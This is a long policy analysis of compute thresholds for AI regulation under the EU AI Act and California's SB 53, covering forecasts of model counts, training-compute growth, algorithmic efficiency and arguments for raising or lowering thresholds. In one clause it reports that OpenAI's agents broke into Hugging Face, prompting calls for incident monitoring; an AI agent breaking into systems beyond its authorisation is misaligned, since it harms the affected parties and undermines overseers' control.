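In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. As of 18 November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a running list of short analyses, included test results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but no estimate of its training compute.

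### Forecasts to 2030

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Kumar and Manning (2025) started with the AI industry's total compute use, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training models for release, falling to 30% in 2027, and divided this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

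Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projected the compute used in the largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that other models' training compute would be distributed below that level much as it had been since 2010.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2025 | 45 | 32–64 |
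| | 10^25 | End of 2026 | 77 | 51–119 |
| | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| | 10^26 | End of 2025 | 7 | 3–11 |
| | 10^26 | End of 2026 | 24 | 12–38 |
| | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges cover 90% of their simulations. Epoch AI bases its ranges on a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario and doesn't assign a probability to either.

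The two forecasts nearly agree on the number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2026. Their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both rely on the same Epoch AI database. Their forecasts for the end of 2027 are far apart, at 47 and about 80 models.

The database includes only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or set a record on a test. Large models nearly always qualify, but smaller ones often don't. Of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in the spring of 2025, only 156 were notable. The undercount at 10^25 FLOP will grow as the largest training runs move further above that level. However, the forecasts also include models that the EU's rules would not cover, such as Chinese models not offered in Europe.

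Erben and colleagues' forecast was much vaguer. Their estimates for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. The low end was out of date before the study came out, since Epoch AI had counted 30 such models by April 2025. The high end was about 60 times the mid-2025 tally. A range that wide would have been little help to an official deciding how many staff to hire.

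Epoch AI's pessimistic scenario may be the most useful for lawmakers because it shows how the number of models above a fixed threshold can keep rising for years after the largest runs stop growing. The scenario assumes that companies finish the computing clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their spending on the largest runs, with only one or two developers maintaining even that level of spending. It still produces 61 models above 10^26 by 2030.

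#### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tried a frontier-relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Their central estimate is that 14 to 16 new models a year would cross it from 2025 to 2028, with almost no upward trend, though the 90% ranges stretch from 6 to 35. These are yearly counts, while the totals for fixed thresholds are cumulative.

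The number stays steady only if the largest training runs keep growing. For 2024, the same calculation gives 31 models, about twice as many as for later years. The largest 2024 model in the data, GPT-4o, used less compute than Google's Gemini Ultra had in 2023. When the largest run doesn't grow from one year to the next, more of the other developers' models come within a factor of ten of it.

Grok 4 is the largest known run, so such a threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25. Six of the 25 models with a figure in the mid-2025 tally reach it. The estimates for two of them, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4, are exactly at the threshold, and neither is precise.

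#### How the forecasts have done

In an older projection, Epoch AI assumed that training compute would grow fourfold each year and expected the first model above 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The first was Grok-3, released in February 2025, so the projection was only slightly early.

The newer forecasts for the 10^25 threshold were close to the actual count in the first half of 2025. The count rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 by mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's central estimate rises from 23 to 45 over 2025, which implies about 34 by mid-2025. There is no comparable count for 2026. Bertuzzi's report in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months is consistent with the forecast total of 77 by December, but it was also a prediction.

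There is less evidence about models above 10^26. Grok 4 brings the known total to three, the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025. Either developers trained fewer models this large than the forecast assumed, or they published too little about them for anyone to notice, and the public record doesn't show which.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. They consider this strong evidence that the forecasts will hold, but it is weaker than that because they built the method on data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years.

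### The growth of training compute

Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. At fivefold a year, compute doubles about every five months. For a wider set of models, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Both figures are consistent with the growth of four- to fivefold a year since 2018 that Erben and colleagues used.

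However, a recent change has little effect on a long-run average. If compute grew fivefold a year for five years and then not at all for a year, the six-year average would still be 3.8-fold a year. The November update therefore does not show that the largest runs grew fivefold in 2026.

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, training for longer and buying better chips, and each has contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. Running each chip closer to its top speed has helped very little. Epoch AI found a gain of about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with data.

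Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in training compute, because extending a run beyond about nine months doesn't make economic sense. The length of the largest runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027, though it could be as late as 2029.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Together with longer runs, that allows the compute used in the largest run to grow about 3.5-fold a year. For it to grow fivefold a year, a developer has to devote a larger share of the world's new chips to its largest run every year, and it can't do that indefinitely.

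Training compute still has plenty of room to grow. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of top speed, it could perform 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, ten times as many as Grok 4's training took. A training run at that rate would pass California's threshold in about two days. This is a possible run rather than an actual one, since the data centre's owner also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

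### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

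Epoch AI's explanation is that extra compute had become far more valuable in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining costs an extra $400 million.

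Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would match the $202 million model. The saving varies a lot between tests, and the estimate is based on limited data.

OpenAI could have used the same methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the spare compute for experiments. A larger model takes longer to run through practice tasks, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

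These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. The EU guidelines exclude most experiments from the count, so a new model's official total can be lower than its predecessor's even if it took more compute to develop.

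GPT-5 was an extreme example of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but was not clearly better than its rivals. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so most of the best models in this period were above the EU threshold and below California's.

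Epoch AI did not expect this to last. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but there is no published figure for its training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the prediction was right.

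### Has scaling stalled?

People who say scaling has stalled may mean that pretraining runs have stopped growing, that total training compute has stopped growing, or that models have stopped improving. The evidence differs greatly among these three claims.

#### Pretraining

Pretraining at OpenAI seems to have paused. SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's pretrained model, so for 18 months the company's progress came from post-training alone. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that the press began declaring scaling dead in late 2024, and that the disappointed reaction to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm it.

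GPT-4.5 did about as well on tests as its pretraining compute would predict, or slightly better, according to an estimate by tmychow. The estimate of how much scores should rise with pretraining compute came from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which were released within eight months of one another and ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. More pretraining still produced better models, but post-training had become a much cheaper way to improve them.

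The pause ended in 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that GPT-5.5, released in April, was OpenAI's first increase in pretraining scale since GPT-4.5, and that Anthropic also had a newly pretrained model. This is good evidence against a permanent plateau, but it comes from industry analysts, and OpenAI has not published the size of the increase.

Nvidia and OpenAI said that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. In the same analysis, SemiAnalysis says that only the reinforcement learning ran at that scale, not the pretraining.

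#### Total training compute

Post-training on 100,000 of the newest chips now adds a significant amount of compute, which an estimate based only on pretraining text will miss. Total training compute could therefore have grown through 2025 even at companies whose pretraining compute had not. The known totals show little sign of this growth. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3. For 2026, the only evidence is indirect, such as the new data centres and the larger pretraining run behind GPT-5.5. It suggests that training compute is growing, but the rate is unknown.

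Final training runs are also becoming a less reliable measure of how much compute goes into AI development. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* used the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs accounted for less than half of their research and development spending on compute.

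#### Capabilities

AI models are still improving. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training have gained 6 points a year. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

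Part of that rise came while OpenAI was reusing a single pretrained model. A regulator who tracked only the size of pretraining runs would have seen almost no change at OpenAI between GPT-4o and GPT-5, except for GPT-4.5.

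## What is the case for raising the thresholds?

The case for raising the thresholds is strongest in the EU. The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for models that match the most advanced of the day, and the largest known training run has grown about tenfold since lawmakers agreed on 10^25. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would restore the original gap between it and the largest run. But some of the models this would release from those duties may still be dangerous, and the Commission's power to bring individual models back under them is poorly suited to a model that has fallen behind the leaders.

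Erben and colleagues make the fullest case for raising the EU's threshold in their October 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre. They recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising it from 10^25 to 10^26, because the current figure "would capture too many models", including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But they also write that there is no clear answer to what the best level is, and that 10^25 may be reasonable if the EU wants to cover more than the leading models. The study is outside advice, and its editors warn readers not to take it as the Commission's position.

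### The law is aimed at the leading models

The argument starts from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which the Commission interprets as a comparison with the best models at any given time. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition once others overtake it, even though its training compute is still above the threshold.

When Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023, its threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run, Google's Gemini Ultra (about 5 × 10^25 FLOP). The threshold is now about a fiftieth of the largest known run, Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP). Raising it tenfold, to 10^26, would restore the original ratio, so on this view the increase would be a routine update.

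The recommended number fits the target of 10 to 20 models less well. If the EU had adopted the recommendation on the day the study came out, the class would have shrunk from more than 30 known models to about three, with none from OpenAI or Google. The threshold is meant to cover the most advanced models, but GPT-5, one of the most advanced in the world, would probably have been below it.

The choice of 10^26 makes more sense as an allowance for future growth. Erben and colleagues expected training runs to keep getting larger, and a threshold has to remain useful until the next revision.

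### Regulators can examine only so many models

A regulator has a limited number of people with the skills to check a provider's safety tests. Erben and colleagues worried that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 by 2026 and overwhelm the AI Office. They listed how many models the office could handle as an open question. The figure of 10 to 20 is therefore a judgement about a manageable number rather than a measurement of the office's capacity.

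The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. If 77 models are above 10^25 by the end of 2026, as forecast, the safety team will have about one person for every two models, compared with almost two people per model if there were only 20. The New York Times found in September that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

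But the Act does not require the office to examine every model. Providers evaluate the models, and the office can start by asking for information. If the answers are insufficient, it may then test a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Chloé Touzet of the organisation SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most capable models. The office already seems to be doing so, since it sent its first safety questions to only about ten companies.

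Supporters of a higher threshold can reply that a duty nobody checks works poorly, because careful companies spend money complying while careless ones just file paperwork. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), similarly complains that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including declarations of compute, but they do not ask for the duties to cover fewer models.

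A government's capacity to oversee models also depends partly on its own choices. California recently passed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If outside organisations do more of the assessments, the number of civil servants no longer limits how many models the law can cover.

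### Duties on trailing models may cost more than they protect

The costs of testing, security and incident reporting burden small developers most. Erben and colleagues warn that a threshold covering too many models could keep smaller companies, and research institutes that release models, out of the European market. The French and German demands for a higher threshold stem from the same concern.

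The problem gets worse each year because computing gets cheaper, so a threshold that once covered only rich companies gradually reaches companies with ordinary budgets. Erben and colleagues cite a trend in which the price per operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, the 10^25 FLOP run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $4 million in 2026.

Meanwhile, the extra duties may protect people less over time. Someone who wants help breaking into a computer network will generally use the best model available, so imposing the duties on a much weaker one prevents little harm. Erben and colleagues also point out that a once risky model may become less so because newer models help to defend against it, or because people have built up resilience. For example, attackers have less to gain from a model that can find flaws in software once defenders have used it, or a better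 one, to find and fix the flaws in their own code.

The argument is plausible but has very little measurement behind it. The study doesn't estimate what the duties cost a provider or include safety tests of older models, and its authors acknowledge that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". They suggest a good test. If evaluations of the models in the class keep showing minimal risk, the threshold is probably too low. The Commission has been able to enforce its demands for such evaluations since August 2026, and it could look at the results for models between 10^25 and 10^26 before deciding to release them all from the duties.

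### How long would 10^26 last?

Not long, if training compute keeps growing at the rate that the study assumes. The time needed for tenfold growth is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

- at fourfold growth a year, log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months
- at fivefold growth a year, log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months

Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to be raised regularly, in line with the growth in training compute. Even a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for the compute used in training runs to double in that time.

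The study's recommended threshold of 10^26 FLOP may already be out of date. If the Commission published a draft in December 2026 and the new threshold took effect in May 2027, that would be 22 months after the release of Grok 4. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would by then have reached about 6 × 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. A threshold set at a fifth of that, the same ratio as in 2023, would be between 1.3 × 10^27 and 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times the recommended figure. If the largest run has not grown since Grok 4, 10^26 is still a fifth of it. Nobody outside the companies knows which growth assumption is closer to the truth.

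Forecasts of the number of models also suggest that raising the threshold once would help for only a limited time. Kumar and Manning expect about 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, slightly more than the 77 they expect above 10^25 at the end of 2026. A regulator who thinks 10^25 covers too many models today would have the same objection to 10^26 two years later.

Regular increases also make sense only if the best models need ever larger training runs. Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving the same pretrained model with post-training that used little compute, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this. SemiAnalysis has since reported that OpenAI worked in roughly this way for 18 months. Post-training has come to use far more compute since then, so the warning may not apply to the models of 2026, but an automatic tenfold increase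 every year and a half would be risky because the warning could still prove right.

### Industry and the case for a narrow law

Some industry critics object to using compute as a criterion at all. During the negotiations on the AI Act, Google (2023) argued that any additional tier should depend on how models perform in tests, not on compute, the number of users or training data. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, later criticised thresholds based on a single number as a departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another.

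Both arguments would apply at any threshold. A company that considers compute a bad measure at 10^25 should also consider it a bad measure at 10^26. But a higher threshold would subject fewer companies to a crude test, which may be why CCIA simply asked for an increase.

California's threshold is already where Erben and colleagues want the EU's to be. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises the combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for being clear and narrow in scope. It favours disclosure over technical requirements because experts still disagree about which model behaviour is dangerous, and it raises the concern that companies will file quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed. A law that covered many models behind the frontier would collect many more such filings.

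Reason Foundation wants California to keep updating its definition of the frontier, because a fixed threshold of 10^26 will miss efficient new models while still covering inefficient old ones. It does not ask for a higher threshold, which would exempt the old models but still miss the new ones.

The case for covering fewer models grows stronger as the duties become heavier. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked California to extend SB 53, for example by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Governor Newsom's experts went further and recommended independent testing at every stage of development. Covering a harmless model by mistake imposes a small burden when the developer has to publish a report, but a large one when outside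 testers have to follow the model from training to release. Legislators could reasonably combine stricter duties with a higher threshold.

Singer and colleagues, however, describe the present law, SB 53, as a way to produce evidence about AI risks so that later laws can be better. Raising the threshold now would cut off evidence about the models it exempted before the state has published its first summary of incidents.

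### Models that are behind but still dangerous

The hardest objection to answer is that a capability does not become harmless because another company has surpassed it. The signatories of the November open letter argue that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, have acquired dangerous abilities to carry out cyberattacks. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover a model of this kind trained with, say, 2 × 10^26 FLOP (Anthropic has not published the real figure). The next tenfold increase in the threshold, due within 20 months on the arithmetic above, would exempt the model only because other companies had trained larger ones, although its own abilities would be unchanged.

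Some models between 10^25 and 10^26 may already be dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which treated 10^25 as the frontier at the time, warns that models at that level "may already include dangerous capabilities". It considers 10^24 the most cautious choice but accepts that this might create unnecessary burdens.

The argument that criminals will use the best model is also weak because a less capable model may be more useful to them if its weights are public. Anyone can download such a model and train away its refusals, whereas the developer of a leading model can refuse harmful requests and close suspicious accounts. At present, an open licence does not exempt a model's developer from the systemic-risk duties, and models in that class cannot use the documentation exemptions available to some other open models, according to Arab 48's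 *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A higher threshold would lift the extra duties from open models below it and could make some of them eligible for those exemptions.

Societal adaptation is a valid answer to this objection, but its pace doesn't depend on how fast training compute grows, which is tenfold every 17 to 20 months. A company can fix a software flaw in days, while preparing hospitals and vaccine makers for a new pathogen takes years. Adaptation is a reason to release a model when there is evidence that society can cope with it, which might be before or after the next threshold increase.

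Raising the threshold would remove ordinary models from the class in one step. Opponents of an increase can reply that a provider can already argue its way out, but the burden of proof is on the provider, as Orrick notes, and the law treats such exceptions as rare. Kumar and Manning's central forecasts put about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 at the end of 2026. If most of their providers applied, a small office would have to decide dozens of cases to confirm that ordinary models don't belong in the class.

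### Could designation bring them back?

Erben and colleagues rely on designation to catch dangerous models below a higher threshold. They would lower the threshold only as a "last resort", after other forms of oversight had failed. Designation would work only if the Commission could find the dangerous models, had the staff to deal with them and could meet the legal test.

The AI Office can often find models outside the systemic-risk class that may pose systemic risk. Providers of general-purpose models must generally document their training compute and give the documentation to the office on request, even for models outside the class, though some open models outside it are exempt. The scientific panel of 60 experts can also alert the office to a model. But providers outside the class have no duty to report serious incidents or evaluate systemic risks, so the office would know much less about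 a model once it left the class.

The workload depends on how many models are dangerous. If one designation takes six months of one person's time, including tests, the provider's response and a reasoned decision, designating five of the 53 models would take two and a half person-years. Designating half of them would take about 13 person-years, or a third of the safety team's time for a year. Providers could then ask for a reassessment every six months. Designation could handle a few exceptions, but a higher threshold would save little work if many of the models it exempted had to be designated.

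The legal test is the bigger obstacle. To designate a model, the Commission must conclude that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An efficient model like GPT-5 would have met that test in 2025, however little compute it took. An older model with a very large number of business users might meet it through its impact. A little-used model that is two years behind the leaders, but can still help someone make a weapon, is hard to fit under either capabilities or impact. The Commission could add criteria to Annex XIII, but it cannot use a delegated act to change the equivalence test, which is in Article 51. Designation would therefore work well for efficient new models, but it may not reach the less advanced models that a higher threshold would release from the rules.

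California has no such power. If the Legislature raised the threshold to 10^27 and a model at 5 × 10^26 turned out to be dangerous, the state would need another law to bring it back under SB 53. Even the EU-based argument gives California little reason to go above 10^26, particularly while only three models are publicly known to have passed that level.

The EU could instead keep its 10^25 threshold and focus supervision on a smaller group of models above it. ICFG, another Brussels think tank, recommends adding a third tier to the AI Act for models with severe systemic risk. Providers just above 10^25 could then have lighter duties, such as notifying the Commission and reporting serious incidents, while the office spent most of its time on the top tier. The office would still receive some information about trailing models without treating them like the leading ones. But Parliament and the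 Council would have to amend the law to add this tier.

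## What is the case for lowering the thresholds?

If lawmakers want to cover every model above a certain level of danger, they have to lower the thresholds as better methods let developers reach that level with less compute. This reasoning is sound, and the required compute is probably falling several-fold a year. But estimates of the rate range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, which is too wide to justify any particular threshold. A threshold low enough to keep covering the dangerous models could also cover hundreds of ordinary ones.

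### The same danger for less compute

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a threshold must be lowered if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

Efficiency also increases the number of people who can build such a model. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, very fast progress could mean that soon after the leading models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices can afford to train similar models themselves.

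Wrongly covering a harmless model also does less harm than missing a dangerous one. If a regulator covers a harmless model, its developer does unnecessary work until someone corrects the mistake. If the regulator misses a dangerous model, the developer may publish its weights. Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse, since the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and anyone can copy them. This is a good reason to set the threshold somewhat too low rather than somewhat too high.

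### DeepSeek and the open models behind the leaders

In early 2025, DeepSeek made this theoretical worry a practical problem for the Commission. The company trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to Erben and colleagues. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has about the same top speed. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would need about 140 days to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is longer than most large training runs last. Epoch AI estimates that training a later model in the series, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, took a total of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold.

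In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI compared models' training compute with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. In Scher's data, the first model to score at least 65 was Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose weights anyone can download, reached that level 82 days later with roughly 1/130 of the compute.

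A lag of under three months is probably too short to be typical. Scher's data leave out closed models without a compute estimate, and one of those may have reached 65 before Grok 4. A critic of the analysis also pointed out that xAI is widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the compute gap would be smaller in a comparison with OpenAI or Google. The comparison is more than a year old. Still, it shows that a model well under 10^25 could come close to the best in the world.

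One likely reason is that followers can learn from the leaders' models. Epoch AI cites an early example of distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute used to train the original. Distillation helps followers more than leaders because someone has to train the large model first, but it is still a problem for a regulator trying to limit how many people have a dangerous capability.

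### How fast is efficiency improving?

The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a known relationship between a model's error in predicting text, its number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D):

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

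E is the error that remains however large the model and its training data become, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers then treated better methods as if they made the model and its data larger every year, and looked for the rate of growth that best fitted the results of real models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two- to sixfold. But the 8.4-month estimate is historical, since its data stop in 2023, and it covers only pretraining.

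Epoch AI's newer estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In this equation, k is how much the score rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained four sizes in each generation with the same methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

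The result depends heavily on those 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 generation alone gives an estimate of a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range is a factor of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

Scher measured something slightly different, which he calls catch-up progress. This is how quickly the compute needed to reach a certain score falls after a model first reaches it. For each of several scores, he drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of which scores had the best data was 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60.

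Scher's rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the averages are fragile. The critic suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 accounted for the result. Scher removed both and got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic then withdrew the point but still considered the method unreliable. Scher expects about twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

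He also checked the result against a single pair of models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about fortyfold in a year. However, the newer model writes much longer answers as it reasons, so the extra compute needed each time someone uses it offsets some of the saving in training.

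| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Catch-up, including post-training methods, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI's essay | Author's best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× |

The guess in the last row comes from a researcher who also worked on the 2024 study. He now thinks that study could have overstated the growth rate by up to a factor of nine, because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time.

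Catch-up progress is the right metric for a law aimed at a level of danger, since it includes everything a follower can use, such as distillation and data from other models. It is also the hardest to measure. Scher made a checkable forecast that by 29 September 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's level with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. His critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Although they disagreed about the method, both expected the compute needed to reach that level to fall more than tenfold in one year.

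### How low would the threshold have to go?

The threshold that keeps covering the same capability is

new threshold = old threshold ÷ (yearly gain)^years

At 3× a year, for example, training a model in late 2026 to match the capability of a 10^25 FLOP model from late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP (10^25 ÷ 3^3). The last column of the table applies the same formula to California's threshold, from the signing of SB 53 in September 2025 to the date a new figure would normally take effect.

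| Yearly gain | 10^25 in late 2023, by late 2026 | 10^26 in September 2025, by January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| 20× | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^22 |

Even the slowest of these rates would take California's threshold below the EU's current one. At 6× a year, the EU's threshold for systemic risk would already be under 10^23. The Commission's guidelines only begin to treat a model as general-purpose at that level, so the law's strictest class would start at less compute than its most basic one.

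The bottom row is hard to believe. It implies that anyone with a single H100 could match a leading model of 2023 in about 32 hours, the time the chip would need to perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations at 40% of its top speed. Scher doesn't claim this, and his data cover only about two and a half years. But the row shows how quickly an error in the rate compounds, and why a regulator shouldn't write any of these rates into law as an automatic yearly cut.

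### Why the required compute may fall more slowly

All the figures in the table assume that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that small runs benefit less. They trained small models with and without some of the main improvements in design and training since 2012. These improvements raised efficiency less than tenfold at this scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain by 2023 reported in the 2024 study.

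Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. In the study's experiments, a Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. By the study's extrapolation, the two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

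This weakens the calculation for 2023 to 2026, which compares a large run with a much smaller one using rates that researchers measured while runs were growing. The large 2023 run also used a Transformer already, so a 2026 model can't gain from that switch again. Epoch AI's essay gives a rate of 2.23× a year for runs of about 10^23 FLOP, based on the same experiments. At that rate, the EU's figure would have fallen to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP after three years, more than twice the result at 3×.

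The experiments have a serious weakness of their own, because the largest used about 10^18 FLOP and the researchers had to extrapolate to runs 100,000 times larger. They also didn't test better training data or post-training. The essay's author thinks data may account for much of the real improvement. He points out that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which larger runs can't easily explain.

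*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question on about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. It used older models to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked whether newer models beat it. The old limits held almost exactly on four of six tasks, but the limit in mathematics kept rising.

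So newer models below the threshold may be much better than older ones at some tasks and hardly better at others. Before lowering the threshold, a regulator would need to know whether models' skill at hacking or biological weapons work has improved as it has in mathematics or barely changed, as in the four stable tasks. The regulator can't learn this from general test scores, but could by repeatedly testing new models trained with the same amount of compute for dangerous capabilities.

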